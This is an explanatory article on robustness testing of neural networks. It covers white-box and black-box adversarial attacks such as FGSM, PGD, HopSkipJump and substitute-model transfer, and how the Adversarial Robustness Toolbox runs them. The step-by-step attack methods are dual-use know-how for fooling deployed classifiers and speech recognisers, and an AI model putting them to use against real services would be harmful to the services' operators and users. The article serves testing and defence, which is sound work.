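# Black-box and white-box robustness testing toolkits for convolutional, recurrent and reinforcement-learning networks

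## What a robustness test measures, and what black-box and white-box access mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts on examples until the outputs are mostly right. In robustness testing, a tester disturbs the trained network's inputs and checks whether its outputs stay acceptable. Some disturbances simulate accidents, such as sensor noise, blur or snow on a road sign, and others simulate attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates attacks on spam filters to 2004. It dates attacks on neural networks to 2013, when two groups independently used a model's gradients (the slopes of its output with respect to each input) to find small input changes that made it fail.

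An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, and an attack is an algorithm that searches for one. Robustness testing toolkits are software packages that collect attacks and other disturbances behind a common interface, so that a tester can run the same checks on many models.

In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) tie robustness to which input changes count and how much performance loss is tolerable, both of which a tester has to specify in advance. More loss is tolerable in a spam filter than in a model that supports clinical decisions.

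### Local robustness

For classifiers the usual formal version is local robustness, which Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, define around a single input. Write F(x) for the model's decision at x. Then F is locally robust at x, with perturbation budget ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Testers of image models often use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. Under that norm, a budget of 4/255 allows every colour value in an 8-bit image to change by up to four of its 255 steps at the same time.

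A model with two inputs illustrates this. Its score is f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, and it chooses class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. At x = (1, 0.8) the score is 2 − 2.4 + 1 = 0.6, so the decision is A. If each input can change by up to ε, the score falls most when x₁ decreases by ε and x₂ increases by ε, which lowers it by 2ε + 3ε = 5ε. The decision stays A as long as 5ε is less than 0.6, so the model is robust at this input for every ε below 0.12. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that a linear score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

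The definition requires only that the decision stay the same. A network that classifies a picture of a cat as a bus can be perfectly robust at that picture, so testers normally begin with inputs the model classifies correctly. Robustness is also defined for one input at a time. The example model scores exactly 0 at (1, 1), and no budget is safe there, however small. Any model that gives more than one answer has points like that, so a test over a data set reports the share of inputs whose decisions stay the same.

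The number also depends on the norm. The nearest point where the score reaches zero is about 0.166 away from x in straight-line distance and 0.12 away in the maximum norm. Neither norm is much use for changes such as rotation or brightness. Turning a photograph of a car by five degrees alters many pixel values, though a person would still see the same car. Testers state the budget for a rotation as an angle, and the budget for a brightness change as a range of brightness.

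### Attack, statistical test and proof

People use "verification" for activities whose results mean quite different things. The survey by Wang and colleagues counts formal and statistical methods as verification and attacks as testing. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes how the French research programme Confiance.ai groups formal and statistical techniques under "formal robustness". The terms "attacks", "statistical tests" and "proofs" are clearer.

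An attack searches the allowed inputs for one where the model fails. With ε = 0.15, the point (0.85, 0.95) lies inside the allowed square, and its score is 1.7 − 2.85 + 1 = −0.15, which is class B. This one point proves that the model is not robust at x for that ε. An attack that finds no such point does not prove that the model is robust. A tester who moved only x₁ would get the score down to 0.3 and might wrongly report that the model survives. With a real network, nobody can check every allowed input, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) concede in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

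Attack results are usually summarized as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks tried. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, explain that attacks give an upper bound on the true worst-case figure. A better attack can lower this bound but never raise it. Computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no fast general method is known.

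A statistical test draws disturbed inputs at random and estimates how often the model fails. Suppose both coordinates vary uniformly over the square. At ε = 0.15, the failing points fill a small triangle in one corner, 1/48 of the area, so the failure rate is about 2%. At ε = 0.13, it is about 0.3%, and a tester who draws 300 points has a 40% chance of seeing no failures. If none of the 300 draws fails, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. The failure rate depends on the chosen noise as well as the model. If each coordinate instead shifts by exactly +0.13 or −0.13 with equal odds, one draw in four fails.

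Random noise becomes a worse guide to the worst case as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear score because the changes to individual inputs mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all move the score in the same direction. For a linear score over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, with weights of equal size, the worst case is about 388 times the typical effect of random ±ε noise. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a network trained on random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

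A proof covers every point in the set at once, and the 5ε calculation is a small example. Software that produces such proofs is called a formal verifier. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. A verifier that used rougher arithmetic and bounded the loss by 6ε would still be sound, because it would certify the example only for ε below 0.10. It would not be complete, because it would return "unknown" for ε between 0.10 and 0.12. Real networks are nonlinear, so tight bounds take a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues report in their survey that exact methods are feasible only for small networks. Tools such as α,β-CROWN compute bounds for nonlinear networks from the weights.

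So a proof gives a lower bound on the true safe radius, and an attack gives an upper bound. In the example, the two bounds meet at 0.12. For a large network there is normally a gap between them, and nobody knows whether the model is safe at radii within that gap.

Industrial testers often have to work without a proof of robustness because, as Awadid and Robert note, a model may be too complex to prove robust or may lack a formal specification. In the procedure they describe, the tester applies a disturbance of known intensity to the test set, compares the model's behaviour with its undisturbed behaviour, and checks the difference against a tolerance agreed beforehand. If the difference is slightly too large, the tester lowers the intensity until the model passes. This measures robustness only under the disturbances tried, which may be all a buyer needs, but it doesn't guarantee robustness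 to others.

### What each level of access allows

How a tester finds a point like (0.85, 0.95) depends on what the tester can see. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker can submit inputs but has little or no other knowledge of it, and "gray-box" covers everything in between. Black-box access varies, because a service that returns a probability for every class reveals far more than one that returns a single label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they use.

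| What the tester can use | Typical method | Cost in the two-input example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent | One gradient |
| Output scores | Estimating the slopes from queries | Three queries per gradient |
| Final decisions only | Walking along the decision boundary | About ten queries to locate the boundary on one line, then many more |
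| A substitute model | Attacking the substitute and transferring the result | No queries, if a substitute already exists |

**Weights and gradients.** With white-box access the tester reads off the slopes directly: 2 and −3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, then moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss L, the measure of error that training tries to make small:

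x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

In the example, the loss grows as f falls, so the signs are −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂, and one step with a budget of ε = 0.15 gives (0.85, 0.95). For a linear score, no other step within the budget raises the loss more. On a linear model classifying handwritten 3s and 7s, the same method with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

The slopes of a deep network change from place to place, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step leaves the allowed set, a projection Π puts the point back at the nearest allowed place:

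xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL)).

Mądry and colleagues treat FGSM as the one-step case. With α = 0.05, the score in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.35, 0.10 and then −0.15. A fourth step changes nothing because the projection returns the point to the same corner. Iterating gains nothing over one-step FGSM on a linear score, but it helps a lot on a network. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a budget of 16/255. One-step FGSM fooled it on 49.2% of images, and a ten-step iterated version fooled it on 99.6%.

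PGD usually starts from a random point in the allowed set, and testers repeat it from several such points. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they took this as evidence that attacks that use only gradients will rarely do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with far higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

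The two-input model shows how these attacks work, but it is less useful for explaining why networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found significantly more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

**Output scores.** A tester who sees only the score can still recover the slopes. Querying the model at (1, 0.8), (1.01, 0.8) and (1, 0.81) gives scores of 0.6, 0.62 and 0.57, so the slopes are 0.02/0.01 = 2 and −0.03/0.01 = −3. The attack then proceeds as before. This is a score-based attack. It took three queries, one for the starting point and one for each coordinate. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so the same method needs about 150,000 queries to estimate one gradient.

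*ZOO* (2017), an early attack of this kind, uses a more accurate estimate with two queries per coordinate, or 536,406 queries for a 299×299 colour image. At ten milliseconds a query, estimating one full gradient takes about an hour and a half. The attack avoids most of these queries by updating a few coordinates at a time, starting with the important ones. *AutoZOOM* (2018) averages slopes along random directions across the whole image instead of working coordinate by coordinate. NIST reported in 2025 that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

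**Final decisions only.** Suppose the model returns only "A" or "B". A small change to x leaves the answer at "A", so there is no slope to estimate. A decision-based attack starts from a point in class B, here (0, 1). Halving the interval between that point and x about ten times locates where the answer changes, near (0.77, 0.85). From there, the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues makes a small random sideways move, then a small step towards x, and keeps the new point only if the model still misclassifies it.

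In the example, this walk approaches roughly (0.91, 0.94), the nearest failure in straight-line distance, where the larger of the two coordinate changes is 0.138. A tester who reported 0.138 as the maximum-norm result would miss every failure between 0.12 and 0.138, so it matters which norm an attack minimises.

Black-box attacks can need far more queries than white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million forward passes (ordinary predictions) per adversarial example for the Boundary Attack, which is black-box. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. The two attacks produced perturbations of similar size. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries if the perturbation only has to be hard to see, rather than as small as possible.

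Decision-based attacks are useful even to someone who has the weights. Suppose the example model reports a probability, and its designer multiplies f by 1,000 before converting it. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of A at x is then exactly 1, and every slope is exactly 0. FGSM therefore leaves x unchanged. A score-based attack also makes no progress, because a small change to x leaves the output at 1. The multiplication doesn't move the decision boundary, so a decision-based attack finds it as easily as before.

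This problem, called gradient masking, has misled researchers. Defensive distillation, a training method, cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Other researchers then aimed the same attacks at the network's raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, and restored almost all of the lost success. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, needed perturbations of about the same size on distilled digit classifiers as on ordinary ones. A high robustness result from a white-box test is therefore worth checking with a black-box test.

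**A substitute model.** The last method is to attack a different model and hope that the resulting input also fools the target. Suppose the tester has built a rough copy of f, g = 1.5x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.6. Its weights differ from those of f but have the same signs. FGSM uses only the signs, so the attack reaches the same corner and fools f as well. If the copy had the wrong sign on x₁, the attack would end at (1.15, 0.95), where f is still 0.45, and would fail.

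Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build the copy from labels alone. They queried the target for the labels of a small set of inputs, trained a substitute on them, used the substitute's gradients to generate new inputs where its output changed fastest, and repeated the process. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against classifiers from Amazon and Google, with only 800 queries.

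Later results give less reason to rely on transfer as a test. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the iterated examples that fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. One-step FGSM was much weaker against ResNet-50 but transferred better to both of the other networks. Methods designed for transfer do better still, with GRA reaching 46.3% on the transformer. Defences have an even larger effect. Djilani and colleagues saw the success rate of LGV, among the strongest transfer attacks, fall from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence published in 2020. Robust substitutes raised success rates slightly, by 6.49 percentage points on average. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) finds that a popular way of evaluating these attacks rests on an assumption that violates the black-box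 setting.

The same model can therefore seem more or less robust depending on the tester's level of access. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on small photographs that kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under transfer attacks. A tester who ran only the transfer attacks would have considerably overestimated its robustness. NIST gives worst-case analysis as the main reason to assume white-box access, since few real attackers have it.

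Black-box tests also have a practical advantage, because querying the finished product tests the version of the model that will actually run. *Tool Ecosystem for testing and increase robustness of AI*, an undated project proposal from the car-parts maker Continental, lists ways a model can change on its way into a product: a compiler error, loss of precision, conversion to fixed-point numbers or a different data format. A white-box test inside the training software examines the model before these changes.

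### Images, sequences and actions

A convolutional neural network (CNN), such as ResNet-50, applies the same small filters across an image. It is the easiest case to test because the input has a fixed size, its values are close enough to continuous that gradients apply directly, and the output depends only on the current image. A tester can treat each image as a separate trial and use almost the same method as in the two-input example, with 150,528 coordinates instead of two. The difficulties are the number of coordinates and the choice of disturbance, because rotation, blur and fog do not fit inside a small box around the pixel values.

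A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward; long short-term memory (LSTM) is the best-known kind. Small disturbances can accumulate in that memory. Suppose a model adds up the scores of ten frames, nine with a neutral score of 0 and one with the 0.6 from the earlier example. The total is still 0.6, but an attacker who can change every frame can lower it by 5ε per frame, or 50ε in all, so the safe budget shrinks from 0.12 to 0.012. A test therefore has to specify which steps may change as well as by how much. NIST divides attacks on video into sparse ones, which alter a few frames, and dense ones, which alter them all. Text is difficult for another reason: words are discrete, so they can't be changed by 0.01, and a substitute word has to preserve the meaning of the sentence.

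In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into an action, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode. The agent's inputs depend on its earlier outputs. If class A means "brake" and class B means "drive on", a flipped decision changes what the car's camera records next, so there is no fixed test set to attack. A flip may be harmless if the road is empty, and a policy can also fail without one. If f sets a steering angle, a disturbance of 0.01 per coordinate changes the angle by at most 0.05 at each step, but the next observation then comes from a slightly different position, and the environment may correct the error or amplify it. Finding out which requires running the whole episode. Tools such as advrl, which attacks what a policy observes, address failures that develop over an episode.

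## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: one interface for many attacks

PGD takes only a few lines of code, but those lines depend on the framework, the software used to build and train the model. Without a common interface, a tester running ten attacks on models from three frameworks would have to write thirty programs. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library, provides that interface, so developers write each attack once and one wrapper for each framework.

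IBM started the project in 2018, as Cankurt writes in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. Version 1.0, released in 2019, extended the library from neural networks to older kinds of model, such as decision trees. In the summer of 2020 IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation, whose AI and data foundation now hosts it. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* says the aim was to bring AI and security developers together on the same tools. DARPA, the US military research agency, paid for part of the work, according to the project's README, Trusted-AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19*.

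Since version 1.4, released in 2020, the library has covered four kinds of attack. Evasion changes the input to a trained model, poisoning tampers with the training data, extraction copies a model by querying it, and inference recovers private information about the training data. Robustness tests use the evasion attacks.

### Estimators and what they supply

A tester first wraps the trained model in an estimator, a Python object that has the same methods whatever framework the model comes from. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. The basic classifier class has a `predict` method, which takes a batch of inputs and returns a row of class outputs for each input. The class also stores the shape of one input and the range of values an input can take. A black-box attack needs only the `predict` method and these two stored properties.

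White-box attacks need a second class, which adds two gradient methods. `loss_gradient` returns the slope of the model's loss with respect to each input value, and `class_gradient` does the same for each class's output. For the two-input model in the previous section, the class gradient of the score is (2, −3) at every point, and the loss gradient has the opposite signs.

Attacks call these methods instead of calling the framework directly. PGD calls `loss_gradient` in a loop, and HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, calls only `predict`. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation gives the type of estimator each attack accepts.

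| Attack in ART | What the estimator must be or supply |
|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Any classifier; predicted classes are enough |
| Fast gradient method, PGD | Loss gradients |
| DeepFool, elastic net | Loss gradients and class gradients |
| Adversarial patch | A neural-network classifier |
| Decision tree attack | A scikit-learn decision tree |
| Carlini and Wagner speech attack | A speech recogniser |

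These types indicate whether a model provides gradients, but not whether it returns scores or only labels. If the estimator returns 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all the others, ZOO, the score-based attack, can't estimate a useful gradient, and the model looks robust.

A tester can also wrap one ART estimator in another that replaces the true gradient with an estimate from queries, so that PGD can run as a score-based attack. The wrapper adds random noise to the input and estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in the loss. The user chooses the number of noise samples and their scale, and can round inputs to the resolution of real images, such as 1/255. Rounding can remove the noise if its scale is too small. If pixels already lie on the 1/255 grid, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 rounds back to zero about 95% of the time, which leaves very little information for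 estimating the gradient.

### Testing an image network with PGD

Suppose a tester has a CNN, trained in PyTorch, that sorts 32×32 colour photographs into ten classes. The tester passes the network to `PyTorchClassifier` along with its loss function, input shape, number of classes, valid pixel range (0, 1) and the constants that the network uses to normalise its inputs.

The first run uses unmodified test images. If accuracy through the wrapper differs from the accuracy the developers measured, the wrapper contains a mistake, which is much easier to find before running an attack than after.

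The tester then creates the attack, for example with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255, 40 iterations and five random starting points, and calls its `generate` method on the images. In each iteration, PGD gets the loss gradient from the estimator, takes a projected step, and clips the result to the valid range. `generate` returns altered images of the same shape. The tester runs `predict` on them and calculates the robust accuracy, which is the fraction the network still classifies correctly.

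The defaults suit few photographs, so a tester has to choose all of these numbers. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation gives PGD a default budget of 0.3, which on this scale lets every colour value change by up to 76 out of 255. That is nearly five times the 16/255 budget of the ResNet-50 experiments described earlier. A tester who lowers the budget to 8/255 also has to lower the default step of 0.1, which would otherwise overshoot the budget every time and make the search jump from corner to corner of the allowed box. The default number of random starts is zero, so PGD begins at the original image. Nicolae and colleagues describe the Basic Iterative Method, an older attack, as PGD in the maximum norm without a random start, so a tester who keeps the default norm and number of random starts is running that older attack.

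If the tester supplies no labels, ART uses the model's own predictions. This avoids "label leaking", in which an attack that uses the true label encodes information about it in the perturbation, and a model trained on such examples learns to use that information. The prediction and the true label are the same for images the network classifies correctly. When the network misclassifies an image, however, the attack pushes it away from the wrong class and may push it into the right one. Accuracy measured over all the altered images would then include that image as a success. The tester should count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

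### Settings that inflate the result

The budget ε is meaningful only relative to the range of the data, and Nicolae and colleagues warn users to consider that range when they choose it. If the images hold values from 0 to 255 and the tester enters 8/255, each value can change by only about 0.03 of an intensity level. PGD then finds almost no adversarial examples, and robust accuracy comes out nearly the same as ordinary accuracy.

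Normalisation can cause the same error less obviously. Many image networks take pixel values that have been normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, often around 0.225. ART's `preprocessing` setting applies both numbers inside the wrapper, so the budget stays in units of the original image. If a tester instead normalises the images before wrapping the network, the scale is stretched by a factor of 1/0.225, or 4.4. A budget of 8/255 on that scale is only 1.8/255 on the original, so the network looks far more robust than it is.

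A wrong valid range can instead make the network look less robust than it is. After that normalisation, pixel values run from roughly −2 to 2.4. If the tester leaves the range at (0, 1), the attack clips away more than half of the actual range, and the network fails on heavily altered images.

The loss matters because PGD follows its gradient. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) advises users to wrap models that output logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, "where possible to ensure attack efficiency". PyTorch's usual classification loss does this conversion itself. If the network has already done it, the second conversion flattens the loss. On an image where the network is extremely confident, the gradient can then round to exactly zero, as in the earlier example with f multiplied by 1,000. PGD returns the image unchanged, and the tester counts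 it as having withstood the attack. ART's Keras wrapper has a separate setting for whether the outputs are logits, and it is off by default.

Some products clean up their inputs before passing them to the network, and the test has to include that step. One such defence, feature squeezing, rounds each pixel to fewer bits. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it would leave PGD without a useful gradient. A tester can list the defence in the wrapper, and ART then computes gradients back through it, or approximates them if the defence has no usable gradient. A common approximation ignores the rounding when computing gradients but still applies it when making predictions. For defences that change the input at random, ART can average the gradients over many random transformations, so that the attack doesn't depend on the noise in a single one.

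The tester can catch most of these errors quickly by raising the perturbation budget to the full pixel range, which allows the attack to turn any image into any other. Robust accuracy should then fall close to zero. If it doesn't, the fault is almost certainly in the set-up or the attack.

### Repeating the test with labels only

A high score under PGD might still come from gradient masking, so the tester wraps the same network again in `BlackBoxClassifier`. This wrapper takes a prediction function, the input shape and the number of classes. The function receives an array of images and returns the predicted class of each. It could instead send the images to a web service or a device on a bench for classification. The wrapper has no gradient methods, so PGD cannot run on it.

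ART also accepts a stored table of inputs and labels in place of the function. This helps when nobody can query the model any more, but it doesn't work for HopSkipJump, which needs labels for images that aren't in the table.

HopSkipJump finds the decision boundary by halving, as described earlier, but then moves less randomly than the Boundary Attack. It tries many small random moves and records which side of the boundary each lands on. It then averages the moves, negating those that stay in the original class, to estimate the direction that crosses the boundary most directly. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary by halving, and repeats.

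In the two-input example, suppose the attack is at a point on the boundary near (0.77, 0.85) and tests moving each coordinate up and down by 0.01. Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ gives class B, and the opposite moves give class A. The signed average of these moves points along (−1, 1). With many random moves in all directions, the average approaches the true direction, (−2, 3). A maximum-norm attack needs only the signs of that direction, which are already known after the first four queries.

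Photographs need many more queries. By default, ART runs 50 iterations, with 100 random moves in the first. The published algorithm increases the number of moves with the square root of the iteration number, for a total of about 24,000 queries per image before counting the halving steps. At ten milliseconds a query, one image takes four minutes and a thousand images take almost three days. Testers therefore usually run HopSkipJump on a sample of the images, and those on which PGD failed are a sensible choice.

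HopSkipJump searches for the failure nearest the original image and has no budget setting. Almost every image has a failure at some distance, so the tester has to measure how far each result lies from its original and count only those within 8/255. HopSkipJump uses straight-line distance by default and PGD uses the maximum norm, so a fair comparison requires setting both to the same norm. HopSkipJump also needs a misclassified starting point and makes up to 100 attempts to find one. If they all fail, the image appears robust even though the attack never began. A tester can avoid this by supplying a starting image from another class.

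Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, PGD then fools it on 60 of them, and HopSkipJump fools it on 10 of the remaining 40. Robust accuracy on those 100 images is 30%. PGD missed those last 10 images even though it had more information than HopSkipJump, so its gradients may be misleading. If HopSkipJump finds nothing new, the PGD result is more believable, though a weak black-box run can't confirm much.

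AutoAttack, a well-known combination of attacks, automates part of this comparison. ART's version runs PGD, two PGD variants that adjust their own step size, DeepFool and the Square Attack, which uses only scores. It accepts any classifier wrapper, but the first four attacks need gradients, so someone with only a prediction function has to supply a different list of attacks.

ART's AutoAttack uses a different set of attacks from the published version, and Nicolae and colleagues also changed the Carlini and Wagner maximum-norm attack from its original form. Two libraries can therefore give different results for an attack of the same name. HEART, a test library for defence buyers, avoids one such difference by reusing ART's HopSkipJump code.

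### Recurrent networks

`PyTorchClassifier` accepts any PyTorch network, including an LSTM that reads a whole sequence and returns one class. The tester passes the sequence as a single input of fixed shape, such as 100 time steps of 12 sensor readings. One call to `loss_gradient` backpropagates through all the time steps, and PGD changes all 1,200 values at once.

A test of a sequence also has to specify which steps may change. PGD in ART accepts a mask, an array of ones and zeros that protects part of the input, and a separate budget for each value. In the earlier example of a model that adds up the scores of ten frames, the safe budget was 0.012 when an attacker could change every frame. With a mask that exposes only one frame, it rises to 0.12. Both figures are correct, so readers cannot tell which one a test report gives unless it also describes the mask.

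Testers want to run PyTorch networks in evaluation mode rather than training mode, because that is how the finished model runs. But on graphics cards, PyTorch uses NVIDIA's cuDNN library for recurrent layers, and cuDNN can't compute gradients through them in evaluation mode. A user who ran into this while writing an attack reported on the PyTorch forum, in *RuntimeError*, that switching only the recurrent part to training mode didn't help.

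Running the whole network in training mode would make the model look more robust than it is, because dropout, a training technique, randomly switches off parts of the network. Suppose the two-input model had dropout that switched off each input half the time. At ε = 0.15, FGSM succeeds if both inputs are on. If x₁ is off, its slope is zero, so the attack moves only x₂ and the score stops at 0.15, still class A. If x₂ is off, the score stops at 0.3, also class A. If both are off, the attack moves neither. The attack would succeed in only one run out of four, even though the model is not robust at that budget.

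Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network. In training mode, it uses the average of the current batch, so the gradient for one sequence depends on the other sequences in the batch. It also updates its stored averages as it runs, so the attack would gradually alter the model under test.

ART's workaround is to use training mode for recurrent networks but freeze the dropout and batch-normalisation layers. This is the default behaviour, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation describes it under both gradient methods of the PyTorch wrapper. The documentation mentions dropout layers, but not the dropout that PyTorch's LSTM module can apply internally, between stacked layers. A tester whose model uses that option should compute the gradient twice at the same input and check that the results agree.

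Text is a poor fit for this interface because words are discrete. The README lists images, tables, audio and video among the data types ART supports, but not text.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers stretch the interface further, because recordings differ in length and the output is a sentence. ART has a separate group of estimators for them. Their inputs are lists of sound samples of any length, and their labels are strings such as "SIXTY ONE". The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation describes three:

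- `PyTorchDeepSpeech` wraps versions 2 and 3 of DeepSpeech, a recurrent recogniser, and offers a choice of three pretrained models.
- `PyTorchEspresso` wraps models from the Espresso toolkit, including a transformer, which is not recurrent.
- `TensorFlowLingvoASR` wraps one particular pretrained model, and computing its gradients requires a modified copy of Google's Lingvo library.

These wrappers are much less general than the image ones. Someone with a custom recogniser has to write a new estimator or treat the task as classification. An audio example from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox project does the latter, using the ordinary `PyTorchClassifier` and PGD on one-second clips of 8,000 samples each. It needs PyTorch 1.4.0, released in early 2020.

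The Carlini and Wagner speech attack tries to make the recogniser output a sentence the attacker has chosen. At first, it can change each audio sample by up to 2,000 on the 16-bit scale of −32,768 to 32,767. It checks the transcript every ten iterations, and if the attack has succeeded, it multiplies this limit by 0.8 and continues. After ten successes the limit is about 215, less than 1% of the maximum amplitude.

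The "imperceptible" attack adds a second stage. People can't hear a quiet sound close in time and pitch to a loud one, and the attack uses a model of this effect to move the perturbation to where the speech hides it. A weight balances how well the perturbation is hidden against how reliably the recogniser outputs the target sentence. It rises by a fifth after every 20 iterations if the attack is succeeding and falls by a fifth after every 50 if it is failing. An Adversarial Robustness Toolbox notebook demonstrates a PyTorch version of the attack on DeepSpeech.

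The range of the data causes trouble here too. The general version of the imperceptible attack assumes 16-bit audio. According to its documentation, users with normalised audio should multiply the budget and learning rates by 2⁻¹⁵, which reduces a budget of 2,000 to 0.061. If they forget, the budget is a thousand times wider than the signal's entire range and doesn't limit the perturbation. The PyTorch version has a default budget of 0.05. On 16-bit audio that is a twentieth of the smallest possible change, so the attack fails and the recogniser looks robust.

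A targeted test that counts only exact matches with the attacker's sentence can also miss serious failures. A recogniser could transcribe every perturbed recording as nonsense and still pass. The PyTorch imperceptible attack supports only targeted use, but the speech estimators supply loss gradients, so a tester can use them to write an untargeted attack and measure how many words the recogniser gets wrong.

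Results on one speech recogniser may not carry over to another. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, note that attacks and defences behave differently on speech models than on image models, and they call for tests on many architectures. Such tests are harder to run in ART because it has few ready-made wrappers for speech models.

### Reinforcement learning

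The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has no tools specifically for reinforcement learning. The module index in its documentation lists estimators for classification, regression, object detection, object tracking, speech recognition, generation and several other tasks, but no estimator, attack or metric for policies.

A tester can still use part of the library on a policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions. `PyTorchClassifier` can treat each action as a class, and PGD can then search for small changes to a saved observation that alter the choice. The tester usually doesn't know the correct action for each observation but doesn't need to, because ART uses the model's own prediction as the label by default. For a policy that chooses between "brake" and "drive on", this test measures the share of saved observations at which a small disturbance flips the decision.

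The number of flipped actions doesn't measure how much return the policy loses. ART has no built-in support for environments or episodes, so the tester would have to write the loop that feeds each altered observation to the policy, carries out the action and adds up the return. ART is even less suited to policies with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, because the documented PGD attack accepts classifiers and object detectors, and a steering angle isn't a class that the attack can change.

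### Releases 1.19 and 1.20

Recent versions have mostly extended the tools for images. Version 1.19.0, new at the start of 2025, added two evasion attacks, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0*. Steal Now Attack Later targets object detectors, and Rescaling Auto Conjugate Gradient is related to PGD and combines each new gradient with earlier search directions. The release also added BEYOND, a detector for adversarial examples, and let users set how many processes AutoAttack runs in parallel. It fixed a bug in how the PyTorch patch attack picked random positions within a mask, so earlier results that relied on that option are worth repeating.

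ART 1.20.0 added support for versions 8 and later of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, so a tester can't just count correct images. ART therefore has a separate estimator type for detectors, which PGD accepts alongside classifiers.

The other addition was the GREAT Score, which measures robustness without running an attack. It draws images from a generative model, scores each one based on how far the classifier's output for the correct class exceeds the runner-up, and averages the scores. This is quick, and gradient masking can't distort the result because the method never uses gradients. But the average can hide a group of very fragile inputs, and it covers only generated images, which may differ from those the product will receive.

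Version 1.20.0 also dropped support for TensorFlow v1 and MXNet, two older frameworks, and removed the tools and attacks written only for them, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. The Lingvo speech estimator takes a TensorFlow v1 session, so it was probably removed too. Anyone who needs to test a TensorFlow v1 model has to stay on the 1.19 series. The online documentation still describes wrappers for both frameworks, so users should check that their installed version includes a class before planning a test around it.

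In March 2026, Cankurt still listed ART 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the current version. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical security flaw in a component that loads model files, which affects ART up to and including version 1.20.1.

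## Test systems for defence buyers: Armory, HEART, CORSI and TOOL-VAN

ART supplies attacks and wrappers, but an organisation can't test with those alone. Suppose a defence ministry wants to compare aerial object detectors from three suppliers. If each supplier picks its own images, attacks and ε, each can probably find a setting in which its model does well, and the ministry can't use the results to choose between them. So the ministry has to choose one set of images itself and decide what an enemy could plausibly change in them. It also has to be able to rerun the test a year later on the next version of a model and get a comparable figure.

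The German company IABG has built a similar toolkit, the safeAI-kit. According to the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex published by the European Defence Agency, IABG needs annotated images, black-box access to the trained model and information about the test scenarios, and it gives the customer a written report. The kit supports models in ONNX, an open file format that many frameworks can export to, so suppliers can use different frameworks.

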